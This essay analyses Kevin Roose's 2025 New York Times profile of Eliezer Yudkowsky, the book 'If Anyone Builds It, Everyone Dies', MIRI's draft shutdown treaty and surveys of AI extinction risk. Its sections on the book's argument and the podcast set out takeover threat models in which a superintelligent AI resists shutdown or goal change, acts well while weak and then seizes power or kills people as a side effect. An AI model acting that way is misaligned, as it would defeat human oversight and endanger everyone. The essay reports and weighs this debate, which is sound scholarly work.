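# Kevin Roose's 2025 New York Times profile of Eliezer Yudkowsky

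## How Yudkowsky came to demand a shutdown, 2000 to 2025

On 12 September 2025 The New York Times published "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down", a profile of the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky by its technology columnist, Kevin Roose. The occasion for the profile was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that was published four days later. The "it" is superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the development of advanced AI everywhere. This shutdown would go well beyond slowing development.

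Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, left school in eighth grade because of poor health and taught himself from then on. In 2000 he founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. MIRI studies alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Many readers know him for LessWrong, a website he started in 2009 as a blog about clear thinking, and for a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. In *More Was Possible*, a negative review of the 2025 book in Asterisk, Clara Collier still calls him "inarguably the founder of the field", though she adds that MIRI has become isolated within it.

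Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president. In 2015 he, Yudkowsky and colleagues published a paper on "corrigibility", the question of how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Roose came to the subject as a reporter, and in February 2023 he published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. By March 2025 he was telling readers that AI companies would probably claim to have human-level AI by 2026 or 2027.

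People who debate AI risk often ask one another for their p(doom), a rough personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They differ on what counts as a catastrophe and what period the estimate covers. "Doomer", usually an insult, means someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity.

### From building AI to "friendly AI"

Yudkowsky originally wanted to build superintelligence, which he now wants to ban. As a young man, he reasoned that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would be clever enough to discover them and would then do right. If none exist, a world in which the machine kills everyone would be no worse than the present one. He concluded that one should build it either way.

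The flaw is in the first half, because a superintelligence with different aims could be just as clever without being good. Once Yudkowsky accepted this, he saw good behaviour as something a designer had to put in. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features he thought a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need, and examined how its psychology might differ from a human's. He had not given up on building AI, and his views took longer to change fully. In a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates a turning point to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and grasped what they would have done had they worked.

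For most of the next two decades he treated the danger as a research problem. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", a scheme in which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. He also worked on the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and their abilities rise rapidly. Yudkowsky's work on this influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide readership. MIRI began a new research push in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had largely failed.

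### From despair to a policy

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people in the field should aim to improve the odds a little and fail less disgracefully. The date caused confusion about whether he was serious. Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed a later explanation that only the title and one answer near the end were jokes, and that the despair was sincere. He had used much the same language in an online discussion the previous November.

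The essay did not demand a shutdown. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said he had assumed the idea had no popular support. Then friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction from AI, said that maybe we should not build it. He wrote that this gave him a "tiny flash of hope" in a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, which made him widely known. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky responded that six months was not enough and that the moratorium on large training runs had to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, to be lowered over the years as algorithms improved.

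People have quoted one sentence from the article ever since, usually without its first half. He wrote that *if* intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of GPUs (the chips that train AI), governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how to enforce a future international agreement, not asking anyone to bomb an existing data centre in 2023, but the target would be a country that had never signed that agreement. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

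MIRI followed its founder, announcing that public communication and policy had replaced research as its top priority (MIRI 2024). It made the change because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The 2025 book is part of that effort.

### The argument of the book

The thesis is conditional, though people who repeat the title tend to drop the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone dies if anybody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They leave open the possibility that nobody builds it, or that later researchers find a safe way to do so. In *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in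 soon and forcefully. An unconditional p(doom) would have to account for the chance that they do.

The case begins with how companies make AI. Engineers write a learning algorithm, give it data and let it adjust hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the output scores well. They don't write the behaviour into the program, and they can't simply read it off the numbers afterwards. The book describes such a system as grown rather than designed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, has made real progress. But MIRI quotes Neel Nanda, who leads that work at Google DeepMind, as saying in 2024 that it would be ridiculous to conclude from this progress that researchers are on top of the problem.

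MIRI also claims that training does not reliably produce the goals designers intend. An AI has a goal in this sense if it keeps steering towards some outcome whatever gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish steers towards checkmate, and it need not have feelings to do so. MIRI argues that any AI able to carry out long and difficult projects will behave like this, because carrying out such projects consists of doing so. Training scores outward behaviour, and many different inner aims can produce the same good behaviour for as long as training lasts. MIRI's main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. In MIRI's view, a trained AI picks up similar stand-ins for what its makers wanted, and these stop matching what its makers wanted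 once the system is clever enough to find options that its training never covered.

The argument relies heavily on one analogy, between natural selection and deep learning. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random, but says the two are alike in a narrower way, because both find simple solutions that work and then build on them. Whether that similarity is enough to support the same conclusion about deep learning is one of the central questions in the debate.

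Two further ideas explain why a wrong goal would be deadly. Orthogonality is the claim that intelligence and good intentions are separate, so a smarter system isn't necessarily kinder. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead a capable agent to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Such an agent would resist being switched off or having its goal changed, because either would stop it from finishing its task. Humans would be in its way, both as rivals and because they need air, water, sunlight and land that it could put to other uses. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this reasoning as the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and present it as holding only under certain assumptions. The reasoning requires a system with persistent, far-reaching goals, since one that did each job and then stopped would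 have little use for power.

The Times profile loosely credits Yudkowsky with the ideas of orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Bostrom named them and stated them as a pair of theses in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued for the substance of instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Yudkowsky has a fair claim to the substance of orthogonality, though not to the word, because it was central to his break with his earlier views, about a decade before Bostrom's paper.

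MIRI expects that people would lose a fight against such a system. It asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at ten thousand times human speed and so get through nearly two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI grants that waiting for experiments would slow them down, but it expects them to need fewer experiments and to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which work quickly. It doesn't predict how the system would attack, just as a beginner playing the chess engine Stockfish can't say which move will beat him but can be quite sure of losing.

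The last step makes this problem different from ordinary engineering, where people build a thing, watch it fail and fix it. An AI too weak to take over may behave well because it has no better option, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger system will do. The first real test comes when the system is already strong enough to take over, and if the theory behind it was wrong, nobody is left to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident because they see each of these steps as close to certain. Someone who thinks each step is likely, but not close to certain, will get a far lower overall probability from the same list.

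### The treaty

If the outcome does not depend on who builds superintelligence, a careful company or country gains no safety by stopping alone, so Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop. Two of the book's terms, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, are that an international authority would monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, and that publishing research into more powerful or efficient AI techniques would be illegal. Yudkowsky and Soares admit on the book's companion website, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, that they chose eight without knowing where the danger begins. They argue that too high a limit would kill everyone, while too low a limit would hamper a few people with interesting projects.

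*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), prepared by MIRI's technical governance team, invites every state to sign. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen that always includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed another version in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That version starts with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the two countries as governing by unanimous consent while others join later.

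The draft on the book's website sets its training limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report to the agency, which may refuse, monitor or pause the run |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the council grants an exception, for instance for medical technology |
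| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning chips with more than the power of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared facilities under monitoring |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling, and was only near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters would have preferred to limit an AI's abilities rather than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The chip limit, which is twice the book's figure, is consistent with the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. People could keep using existing services like ChatGPT.

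The draft also restricts research, because limits on computing fail if someone finds a way to build more capable AI with less of it. The restrictions cover research on better training methods, training spread over many small sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The agency would decide which research to ban and which to permit under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

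To check compliance, the agency would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in data centres, measure their power use and rerun samples of their declared work. Chips that it could not verify would have to stay off. It would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. A majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Whistleblowers would get asylum, and the agency could interview former AI researchers and keep track of where they work. The drafters acknowledge that clusters of under a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find, although a site with 100,000 is hard to hide.

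A state that refuses to sign loses access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If there is credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence or is about to start, members may impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, or immediately in an emergency, they may sabotage or seize its hardware, or destroy that hardware by military force. They must publish their reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat ends, and the council reviews each case afterwards.

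The draft treaty is more legalistic than the TIME article and sets out more steps before any bombing. The two differ less than they appear to, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would apply to a country outside the treaty that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Members also promise not to treat such a strike as an act of aggression, but the promise would not bind a target country that never signed.

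## What the September 2025 article said

Roose opens by recalling that the first time they met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI was going to kill him. Roose then explains why someone who makes such predictions has had so much influence, asks Yudkowsky five questions, and ends with his own, much calmer view.

The quotations here follow DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, an Indian newspaper's reprint of the article under the Times's name. The reprint has small edits, such as giving word counts in lakh, the Indian unit of 100,000, and tidying at least one quotation. In the passage that the blogger Currier (2025) copied from the original, Yudkowsky says "Yep" twice about the good uses of AI, but DT Next prints a single "Yes". The reprint may also have cuts, though probably not large ones, because a Spanish summary of the original, LET's *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All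 Down*, from a research group at Mexico's national university, contains no argument that the reprint lacks.

### The portrait

Roose first describes Yudkowsky's influence on the AI industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called him "critical" to the company's founding and suggested a Nobel Peace Prize for him. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became its first major backer. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis now oversees Google's AI work. Roose also says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career.

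This is evidence that Yudkowsky was influential, not that he was right, and his influence ran against what he now wants. Altman made both remarks in February 2023, in posts that credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to *accelerate* the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do everything a human brain can). The peace prize would be for speeding up AGI. Roose leaves this out, which makes Altman's taunt look like praise.

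Yudkowsky did not want a profile at first, because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He agreed partly because he hoped to persuade readers to help stop superintelligence. The article covers both his ideas and his life, including his Orthodox Jewish family, his teenage years online with a group of futurists called the Extropians, and his early wish to build AGI himself.

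Roose explains the theory briefly and defines instrumental convergence too loosely, as the idea that a powerful, goal-directed system "could adopt strategies that end up harming humans". That would be true of almost any dangerous machine, and it omits the point that very different goals call for the same means. He does capture this point in his example of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and destroys humanity to get more raw material. Bostrom popularised that thought experiment, and Yudkowsky says it rests on a misunderstanding of one of his ideas.

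Two other paraphrases differ from what Yudkowsky wrote. Roose says that with "death with dignity" in 2022, Yudkowsky turned to helping people accept their fate, but the essay told people to keep working to improve the odds a little. Roose also says Yudkowsky would bomb data centres if rogue nations threatened to develop superhuman AI "in violation of international agreements". This includes the condition about agreements, which many people leave out, but the 2023 TIME article was about a country that had not signed the agreement and so would not be violating it.

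### The interview

Roose first asked whether interpretability, in which he said researchers had made strides, might give people better ways of controlling powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the last 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories. He compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had "changed your mind about rocks falling off cliffs".

Roose wanted to know whether better tools could make the danger manageable, and the comparison to gravity does not answer that. He had not disputed orthogonality or instrumental convergence, and tools can improve while a theory remains true, just as aircraft were developed without refuting gravity. The comparison also wrongly assumes that the theory is as well established as gravity. People have always seen objects fall, but in 2025 nobody had observed a superintelligence. Orthogonality may be close to certain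 if it is only a claim about which minds are possible, but the book's conclusion also depends on which goals deep learning tends to produce. That is an empirical question, and deep learning was not yet the main approach to AI when Yudkowsky formed his views.

Reviewers of the book disagree about what the evidence of those 25 years shows. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world, expected a book full of evidence from the title and object that it isn't one. According to Lawfare's review, much has changed in AI since 2022 but Yudkowsky's pessimism has not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks events have supported Yudkowsky's view and that "any empirically minded person" should be moving towards it. Aaronson's defence is better than the one about rocks, but the two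 are hard to reconcile. If recent events can count for the theory, other events could have counted against it, and Roose was entitled to ask about one that might.

Yudkowsky could have answered more directly that interpretability has progressed but remains far from adequate, which is MIRI's position. Roose more or less grants this near the end of the article, where he writes that the companies don't really understand how their own language models work or how to control them.

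Roose next asked whether Yudkowsky should care at least as much about harms AI is already causing, such as job losses and chatbot users who spiral into delusion. Yudkowsky accepted that some of these harms were real, but he compared the suggestion to telling Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to spend all his time on the Radium Girls. These were factory workers who got radiation poisoning from painting watch dials in the 1920s.

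This is a reasonable defence of how one man spends his time, since someone who has spotted a much larger danger that few others are working on should probably work on it. But the analogy works only for people who already believe in the larger danger, because everyone now knows that Szilard was right about chain reactions. It also exaggerates Roose's request, which was for equal attention, not all of it. And Szilard is an awkward model for Yudkowsky. He helped draft the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that led towards the American atomic bomb, much as Yudkowsky's warnings and introductions helped start the companies he wants to shut.

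The comparison also leaves out one of his better arguments. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may be evidence about alignment, because its makers did not want it to do that, whereas watch dials were no evidence of whether a bomb would work. Yudkowsky made this argument in a podcast interview released the same day. ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats* reports that he cited chatbots that had encouraged suicide as evidence of a systemic flaw, and added that all copies of a model are the same AI. The argument doesn't apply to job losses, since a perfectly obedient machine could cause them.

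Asked whether he was rooting for any AI company, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but that none of this made a difference and the law should treat all the companies alike. If superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, the differences between companies hardly matter once it is built, but they could still affect whether anyone builds it. A company that reported alarming results or lobbied for a treaty would make a shutdown more likely. And if alignment is solvable, as Roose thinks it may be, the care a company takes could decide the outcome.

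Roose's fourth question was about what a shutdown would cost: delayed cures, AI tutors and the like. Yudkowsky granted the benefits and asked, "Is that worth exterminating all life on Earth? No." Nobody would disagree, but the reply treats extinction as certain, which is the point in dispute. Suppose that building superintelligence has a probability *p* of ending in extinction, that extinction would be a loss of size *L*, and that success would bring a benefit of size *B* which a shutdown would forgo. Going ahead has the better expected result only if

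(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

At a *p* of 99.5 percent, the benefit would have to be 199 times as large as the loss. At 5 to 10 percent, the range Roose gives for his own p(doom), it would have to be only a nineteenth to a ninth as large. Even then, a person who thinks the death of everyone would be incomparably bad could refuse to go ahead. A shutdown might only delay the benefits, which would make *B* smaller, though some people would die waiting for a cure. So Roose's low estimate doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, especially since Roose's "catastrophe" need not mean extinction.

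Yudkowsky also conceded more than he had to. The draft treaty spares existing AI services, so people could keep using today's AI tutors during a shutdown. The shutdown would prevent only better tutors and any new drug-discovery systems refused the treaty's medical exception.

Finally, Roose asked Yudkowsky whether he worried about followers who might turn to violence, hunger strikes or other extreme acts. "Humanity seems more likely to perish of doing too little here than too much," Yudkowsky said. He added that it would be foolish for humanity to go extinct because it refused to discuss the threat for fear that somebody might twist similar words and do something stupid.

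Yudkowsky is right that a true warning is still true if a listener might misuse it, but Roose had asked only whether he worried and hadn't suggested that he keep quiet. In the printed answer, Yudkowsky neither says he worries nor condemns violence. The question was also imprecise, since a hunger striker harms nobody else. Yudkowsky was much clearer on the podcast. According to a summary of Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), he strongly advised against individual violence because attacks on researchers would not stop AI worldwide and would hinder the treaties that might.

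That argument is about what works, and a desperate follower might reach a different conclusion. A flat moral refusal would be harder to argue around. The treaty raises a separate issue because it would ultimately rest on military force. In a 2026 debate with John Alioto, the podcast host Liron Shapira argued that proposing a strictly enforced treaty is not a call for violence, because no force is used unless somebody breaks it. This does distinguish Yudkowsky's proposal from vigilantism, but it is less persuasive when applied to a country that never agreed to the rules.

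### Two men and their numbers

Roose reports that Yudkowsky used to predict confidently, "with mathematical precision", when superhuman AI would arrive, but now refuses to. Yudkowsky told him that people once traded timelines like astrological signs and now trade probabilities of everybody dying. If the probability is large and the date unknown, he said, "deal with it. Stop making up these numbers."

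At their first meeting, Yudkowsky had given Roose a figure to the nearest half a percent. Roose doesn't remark on the apparent inconsistency, and a few lines later he offers a number of his own. He also doesn't say when that meeting took place, so Yudkowsky may have changed his mind. The two remarks could also be consistent. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 90 percent and someone who thinks it is 99.5 percent should both want to stop, so arguing over the difference is a waste of time. But that reasoning doesn't help persuade someone who says 5 percent, and most of the people Yudkowsky needs to persuade are closer to that figure.

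The 99.5 percent figure also omits the book's condition, "if anyone builds it". Taken literally, it leaves half a percent for all the ways AI might not kill Roose combined, including a successful shutdown, a technical solution and Roose dying first of something else. Yudkowsky may have left the condition unspoken, as people do in conversation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, puts Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the chance of survival at roughly 0.5 to 2 percent, a similar level of confidence.

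Roose's own p(doom) "hovers somewhere between 5% and 10%", which he calls a rough measure based on vibes. He describes himself as a "tame moderate" and doesn't think alignment is a lost cause. He worries less about a *Terminator*-style takeover than about more mundane ways AI could lead to disaster. He sees "essentially no chance" of stopping AI through international treaties and controls on chips like those on nuclear weapons. The Trump administration wants to speed AI up, he writes, and "doomer" has become an insult in Washington. Even under another president, he argues, hundreds of millions of people would be using products like ChatGPT every day with no clear sign of doom. Without an obvious catastrophe, the benefits would look too plain and the risks too abstract for anyone to "hit the kill switch now".

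Most of this is about politics, and it was a fair reading of the politics of September 2025. It has little bearing on how dangerous AI is, because a treaty can be both necessary and unobtainable. The only evidence that does bear on the danger is the lack of clear signs of doom. That doesn't help to choose between the two men, because Yudkowsky's theory predicts that AI systems will mostly be useful until they are strong enough to take over. Roose's only argument about alignment itself is his question about interpretability.

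Roose writes that Yudkowsky and Soares have thought about the risks for far longer than most people, and that amid the bland talk of maximising benefits and minimising risks, "maybe they deserve some credit for putting their cards on the table". The article closes with Yudkowsky saying he will call the book a success if it helps bring about a treaty. Anything else, he says, would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

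### Who speaks, and in what terms

In the reprint, Roose himself argues against Yudkowsky, but no company leader or mainstream researcher does. Altman appears only through old remarks, and the unnamed company employees talk about fan fiction. Besides Yudkowsky, the two people who speak to Roose by name are Soares and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky was a teenager. Soares jokes that Yudkowsky "wrote 300% of the book" and that he himself wrote "another negative 200%". Goertzel recalls that the young Yudkowsky apparently believed nobody else alive was "smart enough to create AGI".

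The article underuses Goertzel, a knowledgeable critic who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky on the substance. In 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay about the organisation now named MIRI. Roose quotes him only for a remark about character, so readers see Yudkowsky's replies tested only by a journalist's short questions, with no follow-up in print. An alignment researcher would probably have challenged the remark about rocks.

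The article uses a lot of religious language. The headline calls Yudkowsky a prophet, and the second paragraph calls him Silicon Valley's version of "a doomsday preacher". The article describes Rationalism, the self-improvement movement he inspired, as "a religion, depending on whom you ask", and says his beard was of "rabbinical length" until he trimmed it for the book tour. People who think of him as a prophet will tend to ask why he believes what he does and why others follow him, and may never ask whether he is right. Lawfare's review also quotes the label when introducing him.

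*Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, on LessWrong, includes a letter to Metz, another Times reporter, in which the writer objects to this kind of account. The writer says the analogy between religion and belief in the singularity (the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence) doesn't adequately explain what is going on in these people's heads, and argues that a reporter has to understand the ideas to explain why they moved people.

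Some of the personal history matters to the argument. A reader weighing Yudkowsky's confidence should know that he has already reversed himself once, and that he used to make the kind of precise forecasts he now refuses to give. It is harder to see what the golden top hat and the erotic novel contribute. He took the novel off Amazon at a fan's suggestion, grumbling that it wasn't "even all that horny, by my standards". Roose was not alone in enjoying this material. The following month, the New Statesman (2025) gave the exact length of the Harry Potter story, 661,619 words, and mentioned the same 1.8-million-word Dungeons & Dragons fiction that Roose did.

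Yudkowsky's biography can't settle whether he is right, because it supports opposite readings. The Guardian's review of the book, in extracts that Currier (2025) posted, says that a prediction above 99 percent from a man who has thought about the problem for most of his adult life might reflect "a kind of hysterical monomania" or especially thorough engagement with it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets the author aside at the start, arguing that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. A profile can't entirely set its subject aside, but this one could have given less space to hats and more to follow-up questions.

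### The podcast and the reactions

In the *Hard Fork* interview, Roose and his co-host Casey Newton spoke with Yudkowsky for about 45 minutes. He spent part of it explaining how an AI that has nothing against people could still kill them. Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes him as saying that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect". He said an AI might do so on purpose because humans could build a rival superintelligence. His example of a side effect was heat from fusion plants and computing centres. The Earth can radiate only so much heat into space, so if an AI kept building them without limit, he said, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

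ForkLog reports that Yudkowsky also distinguished between training a system to talk a certain way and getting it to act that way once it is smarter than its trainers. In his view, even a clever scheme to make a superintelligence love people would have to hit a narrow target on the first try. This argument addresses Roose's doubt about alignment far better than the remark about physics, because it explains why progress with today's systems might not carry over to smarter ones.

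According to the episode summary, Yudkowsky also largely shared Roose's reading of the politics. He noted the administration's push for acceleration and the chip maker Nvidia's lobbying against limits on sales to China. But he thought the politics could change, since ChatGPT's release had shifted public opinion and a catastrophe might shift it again. In his view, leaders had avoided nuclear war because they did not want to die or lose their families and countries, and the same motive could lead them to a treaty on AI. The parallel is only partly encouraging, because leaders had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas on Yudkowsky's theory no one would survive the first full demonstration of a hostile superintelligence.

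Yudkowsky wanted a broad coalition but was wary of allies whose main concern was jobs. When the hosts raised the investor Marc Andreessen's charge that people like him form an "apocalypse cult", he answered that such critics have no technical plan for controlling a superintelligence. The lack of a plan doesn't show that the danger is real, but it is fair to ask for one from anyone who wants to build a superintelligence. He advised listeners to press their elected representatives for a treaty and to stay away from AI companions. The show notes of Hard Fork linked the profile and, for another view, an article on AI as "normal technology".

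The profile caused little stir among people who already knew the subject. Mowshowitz called it a basic recitation of mostly accurate facts, with little new for his regular readers. He agreed with the economist Robin Hanson, who has long debated Yudkowsky, that it could have been more interesting. But he thought "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith" was a great result for a Times profile.

The columnist Matthew Yglesias, whose comments on the book Zvi reproduces, held a view close to Roose's. He found the proposed solutions unpersuasive and a zero chance of survival not credible, and he too credited Yudkowsky and Soares with stating an unfashionable conclusion. He doubted that superintelligence was imminent, so he did not consider himself a doomer, but he agreed that releasing a true superintelligence at the current level of understanding would be "a profoundly dangerous act". Roose's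 single estimate of 5 to 10 percent does not separate how soon superintelligence will arrive from how dangerous it would be. Roose could hold much the same view as Yglesias, or he could expect superintelligence soon and think it will probably turn out fine.

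## How researchers, reviewers and companies judged the danger in 2025

A p(doom) combines an estimate of how likely anyone is to build superintelligence with an estimate of how likely it is to kill everyone if they do. The book's thesis is only about the second estimate. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence would have a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, and that there is a 50 percent chance anyone builds it. Their p(doom) is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 percent, before adding anything for other AI disasters. If they put the chance that anyone builds it at only 10 percent, the figure falls to 9.5 percent. Someone can therefore be within Roose's range of 5 to 10 percent and still agree with Yudkowsky about almost everything except whether the companies will succeed.

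Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for The Argument, leans that way. She guesses that current projects will produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but far from superintelligent in general. She describes this as accepting the book's title and betting that no one will build the thing. Roose probably doesn't hold this view. He expected companies to claim human-level AI within a couple of years and saw almost no chance of a treaty, so his low estimate must come mostly from optimism about what happens afterwards. It also covers "catastrophe" of any kind, so his estimate for extinction alone should be lower.

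Other people's estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they use different definitions of "doom" and depend heavily on assumptions about alignment and how institutions respond. Still, the extremes are very far apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99 percent and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at effectively zero.

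### What AI researchers thought

The best-known survey of AI researchers was two years old when the profile appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues emailed about 18,500 people in October 2023, offered most of them $50, and heard back from 15 percent.

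One random group of researchers was asked how likely future advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two other random groups got variants of the question. In a separate question, researchers had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

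| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

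The third row's median for extinction through losing control of an advanced AI is twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but careful calculation would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and the figures are best read as rough degrees of worry.

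The last row is the closest to Yudkowsky's thesis, because both are conditional on somebody building the machine. But the median is 5 percent, and only one researcher in ten gave 25 percent or more. So that condition, which p(doom) figures usually leave out, explains little of the gap between Yudkowsky and the rest of the field. Some of the gap may come from timing. His thesis is about current techniques and present understanding, whereas these researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and could imagine two decades of safety research first. But in a similar survey in 2022 that date was 2060, so the time they may have been counting on had shrunk by thirteen years in a single year.

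Critics have also asked who runs the survey and who answers it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's funding links with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, and to how its questions were framed. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence that the result doesn't just reflect committed worriers is that researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

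A larger survey seems at first to contradict this one. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. 87 percent thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks. In October 2025 Karanam, a member of the team, contrasted this result with the book's title in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She called it a clear corrective to the hype about extinction, but added that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4 percent of answers concerned alignment and control.

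The two surveys are compatible. Someone can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan's question measures what is most on researchers' minds, so it can't show that they think extinction is improbable. The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts puts the newer survey's response rate at 4 percent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, since the higher one counts everyone who started the questionnaire and the lower one counts only the responses the team analysed.

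Groups that choose to engage with AI risk give much higher numbers. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the people in one forecasting survey, many of them junior AI professionals, gave more than a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something like extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent on a reworded version of Grace's question among people surveyed at a public event at Harvard before the speakers began. Knowing more about the arguments may raise people's estimates, or people who are already frightened may seek out the arguments, but surveys like these don't show which explanation is right.

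### What company leaders said

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, gave worse odds than Roose. In September 2025 he said at an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He didn't say that this meant extinction, so his figure is more comparable to Roose's than to Yudkowsky's.

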